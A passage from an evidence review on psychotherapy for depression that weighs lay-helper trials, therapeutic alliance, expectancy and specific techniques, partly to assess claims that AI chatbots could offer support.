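Averages over many trials are less impressive than the results of these four. One pooled estimate covers 20 trials, with 5,612 participants, of treatment by lay counsellors from the community in low- and middle-income countries. The average effect was 0.62 standard deviations, but six of the 20 trials found no significant benefit. Most of the trials compared treatment with a waiting list, which inflates the effect. About two thirds treated post-traumatic stress, so the average is also a poor guide to the effect on depression.

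The trials in this estimate gave lay counsellors anywhere from two days to a year of training. Of the 19 studies, 15 described support and supervision during treatment.

*Association of Task-Shared Psychological Interventions with Depression Outcomes* (Karyotaki, Araya and colleagues, 2022) used the original data on 4,145 patients from 11 trials of task-shared treatment for depression. Most of these trials compared the treatment with enhanced usual care. The average effect was 0.32 standard deviations, about half the size of the other estimate. The odds of remission were 1.87 times as high with lay help. If 30 of every 100 patients reached remission under usual care, about 44 would with a lay helper.

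This is a worthwhile benefit from a cheap treatment, but the results varied a good deal between trials, and chance would explain only about a quarter of that variation. Karyotaki and colleagues tested many patient characteristics and found only one clearly linked to how well the treatment worked, the presence of psychomotor symptoms (such as slowed movement or restlessness). Differences in helpers, supervision and local services could account for some of the remaining variation, but the analysis does not show which of them matter.

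More recently, researchers have studied which parts of the manuals help. Papola, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising and personalising task-shared psychosocial interventions for common mental disorders*, reviewed 34 trials and obtained individual data on 10,612 people from 30 of them. They broke each manual into its components and estimated how much each component added to the effect of the others, as a percentage of the symptom scale's full range.

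| Component | Estimated change in symptoms when added |
|---|---|
| Strengthening social support | 9.5 points lower |
| Behavioural activation | 4.2 points lower |
| Problem management | 4.1 points lower |
| Changing unhelpful thoughts | 5.2 points higher |
| Relaxation | 8.0 points higher |

The three helpful components together lower symptoms by nearly 18% of the scale. For a typical patient, this is about 4 points on a 24-point distress questionnaire, according to *Dismantling, REdialing, personalizing, and implementing task SHIFTing psychosocial interventions*, a project report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site.

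If the estimates are right, the choice of exercises affected lay helpers' results, so friendly conversation alone does not explain them. But the estimates come mostly from comparisons between trials. According to CORDIS, Problem Management Plus was the only manual tested in many trials, and no trial compared two manuals directly. A component could look harmful because the programmes that used it had weaker helpers or more difficult settings. The analysis also covered only treatment-specific elements, so it can't show how much the relationship contributed.

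The weak results for changing unhelpful thoughts do fit what helpers reported. *Mother-to-mother therapy in India and Pakistan* (Atif, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) describes adapting Thinking Healthy for helpers with even less background. Many Lady Health Workers said that changing unhelpful thoughts was one of the harder skills to learn and practise, and the new version used less of it and more behavioural activation. Lay helpers may need a method that is easy to deliver well, and a technique that helps when a specialist uses it may not help when they do.

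A good manual and trained helpers do not guarantee success. *Bridging Gaps in Perinatal Mental Health* (Onofrietti Magrassi, Collado and colleagues, 2026) reviews programmes for pregnant women and new mothers in the United States, including Mothers and Babies, a CBT course with a manual. In a trial of the course with 824 women, home visitors without mental health qualifications did about as well as mental health professionals, but neither group did significantly better than the usual community services. Looking only at the comparison between the two kinds of helper would make this trial seem like a success for lay help.

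### Support with almost no technique

Some lay helpers had only a short course behind them. *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness* (Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues, 2021) tested four weeks of phone calls in a study of 240 older adults during the COVID-19 pandemic. The participants had an average age of 69 and received services from Meals on Wheels, an organisation that brings food to people at home. Sixteen lay callers took a short course in empathetic conversation, then phoned their participants every day for the first five days. After that, participants chose how often they wanted a call. The callers asked about people's lives and listened, without teaching exercises or following a treatment plan. The comparison group received no calls.

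*Interventions to reduce social isolation and loneliness among minority ethnic populations*, a review that includes the trial, reports that scores on one loneliness questionnaire fell from 6.5 to 5.2 among people who received calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 among those who did not, an effect size of 0.48. On a second loneliness questionnaire, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Depression, anxiety and general mental health also improved. Kahlon and colleagues also measured social connection but do not list it among the improvements in their summary.

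Four weeks of friendly calls made isolated people feel less lonely and less distressed, at least on some measures. This is good evidence that attention from a kind stranger has value without any therapeutic technique. This trial comes closest to what a chatbot offers when it only listens, though the participants knew the callers were people.

It is weaker evidence about treating a disorder. The participants were at risk because of their age and isolation, and the researchers did not recruit them for a diagnosis of depression. The comparison group got nothing, so the effect includes any benefit of regular contact. In the Thinking Healthy trial, the comparison group also received regular contact, and the trained helpers' patients still did much better.

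Even these callers had an organisation behind them that could act on what they heard. They listened for problems on a set list, such as concerns about safety, food or money, and passed them on for follow-up.

### Choosing people who are good at helping

Strupp and Hadley picked the professors in their study for their warmth, so selection may explain part of what lay helpers achieve. Researchers can now measure this interpersonal ability.

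Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009), in *Therapist Effects*, describe a test of facilitative interpersonal skills, which are the skills a person uses to understand others and get them to accept help. Actors re-enacted eight short scenes from recordings of difficult therapy sessions. The scenes involve four patients:

- an angry man or woman who insists that the therapist can't help
- a withdrawn one who doesn't know what to talk about
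- a confused one who thinks only the therapist's opinion matters
- a controlling one who implies that the therapist isn't worthy of him

At set points the video stops and the test-taker replies aloud as if they were the therapist. Two trained raters then score the recorded replies for warmth, persuasiveness and similar qualities. Because test-takers have to respond on the spot, the test measures what they do under pressure rather than what they believe about themselves.

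Anderson and colleagues gave the test to 25 therapists at a university counselling centre and compared the scores with the progress of 1,141 clients, who had filled in a distress questionnaire at each session. Some therapists' clients improved faster than others'. The therapists' sex, theoretical school and level of training did not explain the differences. Their age did at first, but when the researchers analysed age, the therapists' ratings of their own social skills and the performance test scores together, only the performance test predicted clients' progress.

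The study had few therapists, and the researchers set aside one whose clients did far worse than the other therapists' clients. About three quarters of the session data also came from before the therapists took the skill test, so some of them may have become skilled by treating clients successfully. The trial with doctoral students avoids this problem because the researchers tested the students first. In that trial, the more skilled helpers, trained or untrained, still had an advantage three months after treatment.

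Supporters of common factors can fairly cite these results, since the untrained students had no shared technique and the skilled ones still helped more. But the skill includes more than kindness, such as keeping the conversation on the problem and persuading people to try solutions and give up harmful habits. A person who scores well on it may already do much of what a manual teaches, though informally.

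The counsellors in India, the helpers in Peshawar and the SUMMIT non-specialists all had to show their skills in role plays to be selected. Atif and colleagues looked for local mothers who were trustworthy, patient and good with people, interviewed them, and kept those who passed role plays during training. Their small study of 17 peers and 44 depressed mothers tested whether the approach was workable, not whether it reduced depression. Most mothers found the peers effective, but some peers found the work emotionally hard, which is another reason for supervision.

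The original Thinking Healthy and Friendship Bench trials relied on health workers who already had a job and a standing in the community that a stranger would have lacked. Chibanda and colleagues think it mattered that people saw the helpers as mature and trustworthy. Neither trial describes a test of interpersonal skill, so such a test is not essential.

### The conditions behind the results

The four programmes differed in training, country and method. Anyone who uses them as evidence for another kind of helper, including an AI system, is relying on results from trials with these features:

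- **A trusted role or a tested skill.** Helpers were either established local health workers or people who had passed a competence test.
- **A simple written method.** The manual told the helper what to do in each session and gave the patient something to try before the next one.
- **A fixed course of sessions.** Patients knew when they would next see the same helper.
- **Continuing supervision.** Someone with more expertise reviewed the helpers' work throughout the trial, and in three programmes supervisors, peers or researchers also listened to or observed sessions.
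- **Patients whom someone else had screened.** Trained staff identified the patients, and most of the trials excluded people with psychosis or an immediate risk of suicide.
- **A route to more help.** Three of the four had a set referral path for patients who got worse, were at risk or did not improve.

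## Do the relationship and the patient's expectations cause improvement?

Patients who get on well with their therapist improve more on average, as do those who expect therapy to help. Few researchers doubt either pattern because both have been found so often. But the third step of the argument for AI support holds that common factors produce improvement, so a good relationship and hope would have to cause it and not merely accompany it. The best evidence suggests that a good alliance leads to slight improvement by the next session, and that feeling better also improves the alliance. Experiments show that expectation can change how people feel, but most of them were done in medicine, not psychotherapy.

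### How strong the link with alliance is

Most recent alliance studies use the Working Alliance Inventory or a questionnaire based on it. In the full version, patients rate 36 statements about the bond, the goals and the tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. Typical items in alliance questionnaires are "My therapist and I respect each other" and "We agree on what is important for me to work on".

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 independent samples with about 30,000 patients. It found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome, with a plausible range from 0.256 to 0.299. Only 2% of the samples showed a negative correlation. The correlation was about equally strong in CBT, psychodynamic therapy and counselling. It also changed little depending on whether patients, therapists or outside observers rated the alliance. It was 0.275 in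 23 studies of internet-based therapy, but weaker, at about 0.15, among people with substance use problems or eating disorders.

The correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome means that variation in alliance is associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes (0.278² = 0.077). If both scores follow a normal distribution, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance also have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of patients with a below-average alliance. The link is real, but alliance is a poor predictor of any one patient's outcome.

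The 8% includes ratings from late in therapy, when patients already know whether they are better. Alliance correlated with outcome at 0.30 when measured in the last few sessions and at 0.22 when measured in the first five. Squaring 0.22 gives about 5%, which is a fairer figure for how well alliance predicts later improvement.

Neither figure is the share of therapy's benefit that comes from the relationship. If every patient in a study had an equally good alliance, alliance would explain none of the differences in their outcomes, even if therapy were useless without it. Likewise, runners need oxygen, but it doesn't explain why some finish a race faster than others, because they all breathe the same air. And if a good alliance were only a sign that the patient was recovering, it would still be correlated with improvement, even though the relationship might contribute nothing.

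A popular pie chart from 1992 attributes 30% of patients' improvement to common factors, 15% to expectation or placebo effects, 15% to specific techniques, and 40% to factors outside therapy. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) points out that these numbers are rough impressions from the literature and aren't based on data.

### What else could explain the link

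Early improvement could strengthen the alliance. A depressed man who starts sleeping better after two weeks of planned activities will probably think well of the counsellor who suggested them. If he fills in an alliance questionnaire at the fourth session, his high rating reflects progress he has already made. This is a serious possibility because patients who improve early also tend to finish well. In one pooled analysis, their final outcomes were about 0.8 standard deviations better than those of patients without early gains.

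Some patients may also form good relationships easily and recover easily. A woman with close friends and a steady job may trust a new therapist within an hour, and the same advantages may help her get over her depression whoever treats her. A therapist's technique can likewise produce both the alliance and the improvement. Patients of a therapist who is very good at exposure therapy may improve a lot and like working with someone competent.

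Researchers can partly check these explanations by adjusting for patients' known characteristics at the start and for early changes in symptoms. In 66 studies that reported the correlation both ways, Flückiger and colleagues found an average of 0.25 before adjustment and 0.22 after, a difference that could be due to chance. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) later collected such comparisons from 60 samples with 6,061 participants and found no sign that patients' severity at the start explains much of the link.

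These results make it unlikely that the correlation just reflects how ill patients were at the start. But researchers can only adjust for what they measured, and few measured how easily a patient trusts people or how skilled the therapist was at a particular technique.

### Following patients from session to session

A better design compares each patient with herself. Patients fill in a symptom questionnaire before every session and an alliance questionnaire after it. Researchers then test whether patients have milder symptoms than usual for them in the week after a session with a better alliance than usual. A patient's upbringing, social skills and general trust in people barely change over a few weeks, so they cannot explain why one session went better than another.

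Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, did this for the first seven sessions of therapy. They obtained data on 5,350 patients from 17 studies in nine countries and ran the same analysis on each study. Both directions of influence showed up:

| What came first | What followed | Size of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Better alliance than usual after a session | Milder symptoms than usual before the next session | 0.065 standard deviations |
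| Worse symptoms than usual before a session | Weaker alliance than usual after that session | 0.148 standard deviations |

Each figure gives the change that follows a difference of one standard deviation, after adjustment for the previous score on the same questionnaire. Suppose a patient's weekly depression score varies around her own average with a standard deviation of 4 points. After a session in which her alliance was one standard deviation better than usual, her next score would be about a quarter of a point lower (0.065 × 4 = 0.26). No patient would notice that in a single week. The gains could build up, because lower symptoms then predict a better alliance at the next session, which Flückiger and colleagues describe as an upward spiral. Their analysis doesn't show how much a patient improves through this spiral by the end of treatment.

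The effect of symptoms on alliance looks more than twice as large as the effect of alliance on symptoms, but the comparison is unfair because associations usually weaken as the time between measurements grows. Symptoms before a session and alliance after it are measured about 50 minutes apart, while alliance and the next symptom score are measured about a week apart.

The effect of alliance was stronger for patients whose alliance was good throughout and weaker for those with severe symptoms, so the patients who most need help may gain least from a slightly better session. The results varied widely between studies, and the researchers dropped one dataset because its estimates were extreme.

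Something that changes from week to week could still affect both scores. A patient who gets good news from an employer just before a session might feel warmer towards the therapist that day and less depressed over the following week. Patients also rated both the alliance and their symptoms, so a general tendency to give positive answers could produce part of the link. The design deals with most stable differences between patients, but it doesn't prove that the relationship made them better.

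### Is it the therapist or the match?

Researchers have also asked whether alliance predicts outcome because some therapists form better alliances than others, or because each therapist forms better alliances with some patients than with others. The invented scores below show why the correlation between therapists, or among one therapist's patients, can differ from the overall correlation.

| Therapist | Patient | Alliance (1 to 7) | Points of improvement |
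|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| A | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| A | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Across all six patients, the correlation between alliance and improvement is 0.74, but it is zero among therapist A's patients and zero among therapist B's. The whole correlation comes from the difference between the therapists. Patients 1 and 6 gave the same alliance rating, yet patient 1 improved almost twice as much because therapist A is better.

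*Untangling the Alliance–Outcome Correlation* (Baldwin, Wampold and Imel, 2007) found a similar pattern in 331 patients who saw 80 therapists at American university counselling centres. Patients rated the alliance before their fourth session, and rated their distress at the start and end of treatment on a scale from 0 to 180. The overall correlation between alliance and outcome, after adjustment for initial distress, was a typical 0.21. Therapists with higher average alliance ratings had better results, and patients of a therapist one standard deviation above the mean rating finished 5.8 points less distressed than patients of an average therapist. Among patients of the same therapist, however, those who rated the alliance higher did not do significantly better.

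Baldwin and colleagues took this as evidence that alliance is more than a by-product of early improvement. If early gains produced good alliance ratings, then within each therapist's caseload, the patients who improved most early on should have had both the best alliance and the best final outcome, but they did not.

The argument is clever, but the data limit it. Each therapist had only about four patients, which leaves little to compare within a caseload. The plausible range for the effect within caseloads reached about half the size of the effect between therapists. The result also doesn't show what the better therapists did differently. They might have been warmer, or they might have explained things more clearly or chosen better exercises, and their patients might have rated the alliance higher for that reason.

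Other researchers have reached different conclusions, even from the same patients. Marcus, Kashy and Baldwin reanalysed the sample in 2009 with a method that separates a therapist's usual alliance from their alliance with a particular patient, and found that both were associated with better outcomes. *A relational perspective on the association between working alliance and treatment outcome* (2018) applied the same method to patients in Swedish primary care, whose therapists had a median of eight patients each. Differences between therapists accounted for only 7% of the variation in patients' alliance ratings. A therapist's average alliance was only weakly related to outcomes, but patients whose alliance was better than their therapist's average tended to have better outcomes.

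Most studies that separate the therapist's contribution to the alliance from the patient's have supported Baldwin and colleagues' finding, according to the Swedish researchers. *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship* (Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) pooled 152 studies and also found evidence that the therapist's contribution matters, even after accounting for who did the rating and how each study was designed. Its evidence is less direct than a comparison within caseloads because it used the number of patients per therapist as a proxy for that contribution.

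This dispute matters for AI because one chatbot serves very many people. If alliance predicts outcome mainly because some helpers are generally better at forming it, a developer could look for that ability and build it in, and every user would benefit. If the match between two particular people matters more, the chatbot would need to adapt to each user, because a single manner would suit some and fail others.

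### How much therapists differ, and the part empathy plays

Some therapists get better results than others even when they use the same method. Wampold and Brown (2005), in *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists*, studied 6,146 patients and about 581 therapists using American managed care records. After adjusting for how ill patients were at the start, they found that about 5% of the variation in outcomes was due to therapists. Therapists' age, sex, experience and professional degree explained little of this variation.

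The therapist a patient happens to see can matter a good deal, even if therapists account for only 5% of the variance in outcomes. The standard deviation of therapists' results would then be the square root of 0.05, or 0.22 of the standard deviation among patients. A patient whose therapist is one standard deviation above average would therefore finish about 0.45 standard deviations better off than a patient whose therapist is one below. That difference is larger than the average benefit of lay help over enhanced usual care in the pooled trials of task-sharing.

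Researchers still dispute the size of these differences. Anderson and colleagues describe two teams that analysed the same large American depression trial in 2006 with similar methods. Wampold and Bolt found that therapists' results differed, and Elkin and colleagues found that they did not. The teams disagreed partly because they handled outlying therapists differently. In SUMMIT, differences between helpers accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

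Empathy is one candidate for what separates good therapists from poor ones. Robert Elliott and colleagues pooled 82 samples in 2018 and found a correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and patients' outcomes, almost the same as the correlation for alliance. The two measures overlap, since patients who feel understood tend to report a good alliance. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018), an analysis of 53 studies, found a significant link between empathy and alliance, so researchers cannot simply add their effects together. As with alliance, cause and effect are also hard to separate, because patients who are getting better may see their therapist as more understanding.

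Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, used a language model to rate transcripts of about 2,000 hours of therapy, turn by turn. The ratings agreed fairly well with those of trained human raters. When a therapist responded with empathy or asked a question that explored the client's feelings, the client tended to reveal slightly more in the next turn and to express more sadness or anxiety. Rapport (the bond part of alliance) in the previous session did not predict how much clients disclosed.

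The result suggests that what a helper does at a given moment matters more than the warmth built up between two people, and a language model could copy those actions more easily than that warmth. But the sample had only 37 clients, and the researchers did not know which therapists the clients saw. Saying more about sadness may be a step towards recovery, but the researchers did not measure whether clients got better.

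### Why mediation studies and experiments are difficult

A mediator is a variable through which a treatment produces its effect. Cuijpers and colleagues describe the usual statistical test for one. Treated patients must improve more than a control group, and the mediator must also change more in treated patients. Larger changes in the mediator must go with larger improvements. The advantage of treatment must also shrink or vanish when researchers control for the mediator.

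Alliance can rarely be tested against the second condition, because people on a waiting list have no therapist and so no alliance to compare. Nearly all the evidence on alliance therefore comes from within treatment groups, where it lacks the protection that random assignment gives a trial's main result.

Changes in thinking are easier to test this way, because they can also be measured in untreated people. Cuijpers and colleagues summarise a review of 35 mediation studies in depression, which covered 39 possible mediators, most related to CBT. The strongest support was for changes in negative thoughts, rumination, worry and similar processes. But about half the studies found no mediating role, and only 17 met at least four of the reviewers' six quality criteria. The evidence that specific techniques cause improvement is therefore not much stronger than the evidence for the common factors.

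The most direct test would be to randomly assign patients to a good or a bad relationship with their therapist. Flückiger and colleagues consider this impossible because nobody can prescribe a mutual relationship and no therapist should deliberately offer a poor one. Cuijpers and colleagues, however, describe a possible trial in which half of the therapists keep the alliance steady while the others try to strengthen it.

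In a trial published in 2008, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues assigned 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome to one of three groups for three weeks. The first group was put on a waiting list. The second received sham acupuncture, with needles that did not pierce the skin, from a practitioner who said very little. The third received the same sham treatment from a practitioner who spent 45 minutes at the first visit listening warmly and expressing confidence in the treatment.

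Adequate relief came to 28% of the patients who waited, 44% of those who had the sham treatment alone, and 62% of those who also had the warm practitioner. Because the needles were a sham, the last 18 percentage points came from how the practitioner behaved and how long the visit lasted. This is good evidence that a relationship can cause people to feel better. However, the condition was a bowel disorder, and depression might respond differently. The patients also reported their own relief, and the warmth was combined with extra time and a hopeful message.

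### Does expecting to improve help people improve?

In 2018, Michael Constantino and colleagues pooled 81 samples with 12,722 patients. They found a correlation of 0.18 between how much patients expected to improve, measured before treatment or in its first sessions, and the final outcome. That corresponds to about 3% of the variation in outcomes, less than half the figure for alliance.

Patients fill in the expectancy questionnaire first, so later recovery can't have caused their answers. But their expectations can predict recovery without causing it. A man who has recovered from two earlier episodes of depression has good reason to expect to recover again, while a woman who has been depressed for ten years has reason to doubt that she will recover. Coyne (2021) adds that almost no research on expectancy accounts for one therapist treating several patients. The research therefore leaves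 open whether hopeful patients do well or whether some therapists are good at both raising hopes and treating people.

Expectation is easier to test in experiments than alliance, because researchers can change what they tell people. Vanda Faria and colleagues did so in a 2017 trial with 46 people who had social anxiety disorder. All of them took the same dose of the same antidepressant for nine weeks. The researchers told about half of the patients the truth about the drug. They told the rest that it was an "active placebo", which would cause side effects but not relieve anxiety. Half of the correctly informed patients responded to treatment, compared with 14% of the misinformed ones.

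The trial was small, and patients rated their own anxiety. Still, a difference that large among people taking the same drug is hard to explain without expectation. The result also shows that believing in a treatment can matter even when the treatment has a real effect of its own. Wampold's contextual model makes a similar claim about therapy techniques.

The effect of patients' expectations may also depend on who raises them. In a 2017 experiment by Lauren Howe, Parker Goyer and Alia Crum, a health care provider caused a mild allergic skin reaction in volunteers and then rubbed in a cream with no active ingredient. The provider told some volunteers that the cream would reduce the reaction and others that it would make it worse. These messages made the most difference when the provider acted warm and competent, and none when the provider seemed cold and unsure. A skin reaction is very different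 from depression, but the result fits the contextual model's claim that patients need some trust in the helper before the other routes can work.

### Placebos and waiting lists

Trials comparing therapy with a placebo pill give a rough idea of how much patients gain from hope and attention together. People in the placebo group believe they may be taking a real drug, and they see a clinician regularly. Cuijpers, Turner and colleagues pooled ten such trials in adult depression in 2014. Therapy outperformed the pill by only 0.25 standard deviations, much less than its usual advantage over a waiting list.

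Both supporters and critics of common factors can cite this result, because there is a gap but it is small. The result doesn't settle the argument, because a placebo group also includes people who would have recovered anyway, and because a pill gives patients a different explanation of their problems than therapy does. It does suggest that, for depression, therapy adds only a modest benefit beyond clinical attention and a believable treatment.

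Waiting lists may have the opposite fault. A person who knows that help will come in three months may put off seeing friends, looking for other help or trying to solve the problem. Toshi Furukawa and colleagues examined this possibility in 2014 by combining depression trials that used different control groups. The odds of a good response were 2.9 times as high for people who were neither treated nor promised treatment as for people on a waiting list. If 20 of every 100 people on a waiting list responded, about 42 of every 100 in the no-treatment group would.

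Most of that comparison was indirect, because few trials include both groups. People who agree to a trial without any promise of treatment may be less ill or less keen on therapy, and either difference could explain part of the result. In a direct test published in 2013, John Cunningham and colleagues sent the same self-help feedback to 185 problem drinkers. They told some that this was the treatment and the others that they were on a four-week waiting list for treatment. After four weeks, the groups differed on only one of four drinking measures, the share who drank within safe limits.

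The evidence that being put on a waiting list makes people improve less is therefore suggestive but not firm. If it does, trials that compare treatment with a waiting list exaggerate the effect of every treatment they test, whether the helper is a psychologist, a community health worker or a chatbot. People who join an AI trial because they want the app may be especially disappointed to have to wait for it.

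### The case for common factors and the case against

In a 2015 summary, Wampold compared the effect sizes for alliance, empathy, expectation, cultural adaptation and differences between therapists with those for specific ingredients. Taking these findings together, he concluded that the common factors were therapeutic and that the evidence for specific ingredients was weak. Flückiger and colleagues, including Wampold, go a little further on alliance. They call it a "moderate causal facilitative factor" because it precedes later changes in symptoms, but they accept that this is not experimental proof. Laska and colleagues want services to combine the common factors perspective with treatments that trials support.

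Cuijpers and colleagues reply that no number of correlations can rank the ingredients of therapy or show that any of them works. They also say an American Psychological Association task force was too optimistic in calling empathy, alliance and structured client feedback "demonstrably effective". They follow Kazdin's criteria, which require several kinds of evidence to establish a cause. The evidence for the two main common factors meets these criteria unevenly.

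| Evidence that a factor causes improvement | Alliance | Expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| It changes before symptoms do | Yes, by a small amount, but symptoms also change before alliance | Patients report it early, but few studies track how it changes |
| More of it goes with more improvement | Yes, correlation about 0.28 | Yes, correlation about 0.18 |
| Nothing else explains the link | Adjusting for known factors changes little, but unmeasured ones remain | Patients may simply be good at predicting their own recovery |
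| Changing it in an experiment changes the outcome | Yes, for bowel symptoms, in a package with time and hope | Yes, for social anxiety treated with a drug |
| A theory explains how it works | Yes | Yes |

Supporters of alliance have a partial answer to the demand for evidence that alliance changes before symptoms do. Sigal Zilcha-Mano distinguishes a patient's general ability to form good relationships from changes in the alliance during therapy. The general ability helps a patient use treatment, while the changes may be therapeutic in themselves. Cuijpers and colleagues call the studies behind this idea a step in the right direction but still regard them as observational, which means an unmeasured factor could drive both alliance and symptoms even if alliance changes first.

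The two camps are closer than this exchange suggests. Flückiger and colleagues, some of whom had stressed techniques and others the relationship, concluded from a session-by-session analysis that early symptom relief and alliance reinforce each other. Cuijpers and colleagues think that common and specific factors most likely both play a part, in ways that simple models can't capture. Their main complaint is that the field has spent five decades in what amounts to a pilot phase. Because the role of techniques is also unproven, their argument doesn't support the claim that the relationship is unimportant.

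The third step in the argument about AI is plausible but much weaker than its supporters need. High alliance ratings for a chatbot don't show that it relieves depression, because the ratings could reflect improvement that came from elsewhere. The 8% figure describes variation among patients who all had a human helper, so it isn't evidence of how people fare with another kind of helper. Researchers can learn more by giving every patient the same supportive relationship and adding a technique for half of them, because they can assign the technique at random.

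## Do specific techniques add anything to a supportive relationship?

For mild and moderate depression, specific techniques seem to add little to a supportive relationship. They add more for anxiety disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress, especially when they help patients face what they fear. Most of the trials that found similar results for rival therapies compared one structured therapy with another, so they don't show how patients do with support alone.

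### The Dodo bird verdict

In 1975 Lester Luborsky and two colleagues reviewed trials that compared therapies and found mostly similar results. They agreed with Rosenzweig's "Dodo bird verdict", the claim that all credible therapies work about equally well. Two years later, Smith and Glass reviewed several hundred studies and also supported it. But they estimated each therapy's effect from separate trials that compared the therapy with no treatment, and those trials differed in patients, questionnaires and length of treatment. A therapy could look weak because researchers had tested it on harder problems.

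*A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies* (Wampold, Mondin and colleagues, 1997) set up a fairer test by including only trials that directly compared "bona fide" therapies, meaning ones that their providers intended to work. A therapist with at least a master's degree had to meet the patient, build a relationship and adapt the treatment to that person. The treatment also needed features such as a manual or an established psychological rationale. These rules excluded relaxation tapes, as well as supportive conversations that researchers used only as a control. The meta-analysis found 277 comparisons in six journals from 1970 to 1995.

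When a trial compares two therapies, the sign of the effect size is arbitrary. If CBT beats psychodynamic therapy by 0.3, the result is +0.3 or −0.3 depending on which therapy comes first. Wampold and colleagues first treated every difference as positive, which gave an average of 0.19, or 0.21 after adjusting for trials that contributed several overlapping comparisons. This is an upper limit on the true average difference, because two groups of patients always differ a little by chance. A typical comparison had a standard error of about 0.27, so chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.2.

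Next they gave each difference a random sign and looked at the spread. If some therapies work better than others, large differences should turn up more often than they would by chance. Their test statistic was 241, below the 276 expected from chance alone, so they found no surplus of large differences.

They also reasoned that if some therapies work better than others, newer trials with better methods should find larger gaps, and so should trials comparing very different therapies. Six experienced psychologists rated the similarity of each pair of therapies from 1 to 7. Neither similarity nor year of publication predicted the size of the difference in outcomes.

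Earlier reviews had estimated the benefit of therapy over no treatment at 0.82 and that of a placebo over no treatment at 0.42. The largest plausible average difference between therapies is therefore about a quarter of the benefit of therapy over no treatment. This is good evidence that the choice between established therapies matters little on average, but it doesn't extend to a kind listener who offers no treatment, or to software, because the pooled studies included neither.

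### Exceptions to the verdict

DeRubeis, Brotman and Gibbons (2005), in *A Conceptual and Methodological Analysis of the Nonspecifics Argument*, object to averaging results across disorders, which they compare to asking whether insulin or an antibiotic is better without knowing what is wrong with the patient. Wampold and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They counted about 250 types of therapy and 300 disorders, noted that behavioural and cognitive treatments dominated their pool, and warned against concluding that every therapy works equally well for every disorder. But Ahn and Wampold (2001), in *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, argued that therapies also get about equal results within particular areas such as depression and anxiety.

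A pooled test can easily miss a few exceptions. If 5 of the 277 comparisons had a true difference of 0.6 and the other 272 had none, the test of spread would miss those five about seven times in ten with trials of this size.

DeRubeis and colleagues name four disorders for which one treatment has repeatedly beaten another:

| Disorder | Better treatment | What it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Exposure and response prevention | Muscle relaxation training |
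| Panic disorder | Cognitive therapy | Applied relaxation, in three trials |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | Exposure | Supportive counselling and other treatments without exposure |
| Social anxiety disorder | Group CBT | An educational support group, in two trials |

The panic trials are the hardest to dismiss, because applied relaxation is a treatment designed for panic, and its developer, Lars-Göran Öst, ran one of the three trials in which it lost. The social anxiety comparison is weaker evidence against the verdict, because a defender could say that an educational support group was never a bona fide therapy. DeRubeis and colleagues think repeated wins are unlikely to come from patients' expectations or unusually dedicated therapists. Repetition rules out luck, but it can't rule out a bias that recurs in every trial, such as researchers' loyalty to the therapy they developed. Even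 so, the four cases make it hard to maintain that technique never matters.

Equal results from different therapies are also ambiguous, because treatments can be equally effective for different reasons. Most older antidepressants act on norepinephrine and many newer ones on serotonin, and they work about equally well, but few people conclude from this that both depend on the doctor's manner. DeRubeis and colleagues add that therapy and medication also get similar results for panic and social anxiety, which doesn't show that they work in the same way.

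A single trial settles little, because supporters of the therapy that did worse can usually find a flaw. In a 1991 trial of marital therapy, 3% of couples who received insight-oriented therapy had divorced four years later, compared with 38% of those who received behavioural therapy. The psychologist Neil Jacobson replied that the insight therapists had used sensitive general skills that the behavioural manual left out. On this view, the behavioural therapists' techniques could not make up for their neglect of the common factors.

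### Taking therapies apart

Five years later Jacobson published the best-known dismantling trial, in which researchers remove part of a treatment and see whether patients do worse. Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues (1996), in *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression*, randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to one of three treatments:

- behavioural activation alone
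- behavioural activation plus practice in questioning negative automatic thoughts, such as "nobody at work wants me there"
- the full cognitive treatment, which also tries to change core beliefs, such as "I am unlovable"

Patients who received only behavioural activation did about as well by the end of treatment as those who received the full cognitive therapy package, and they were about as well protected from relapse over the next two years. Aaron Beck, who developed cognitive therapy, held that changing core beliefs was what relieved depression. If he was right, the full package should have worked best. These results revived interest in behavioural activation, which the SUMMIT helpers and the lay counsellors in India later used.

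The trial is often cited as evidence for common factors, but every patient in it received behavioural activation, a specific technique. The results suggest that the cognitive work was unnecessary, but the trial did not test warmth and attention alone. With about 50 patients per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Patients also often improve most in the first weeks, so whichever component comes first can seem responsible for all the improvement.

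Ahn and Wampold pooled 27 comparisons, from studies published in the 1990s, between a treatment and the same treatment with a component removed or added. Treatments with fewer components did slightly better, by 0.20 standard deviations, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 in their favour to 0.15 against them. Ahn and Wampold concluded that the ingredients that theories call essential are not responsible for therapy's benefits.

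Bell, Marcus and Goodlad (2013), in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?*, collected 66 studies with 3,244 participants and analysed the two designs separately. The table shows the larger treatment's advantage, in standard deviations, on the problem being treated.

| Design | End of treatment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a component | 0.01 | 0.08 (could be chance) |
| Adding a component | 0.14 | 0.28 |

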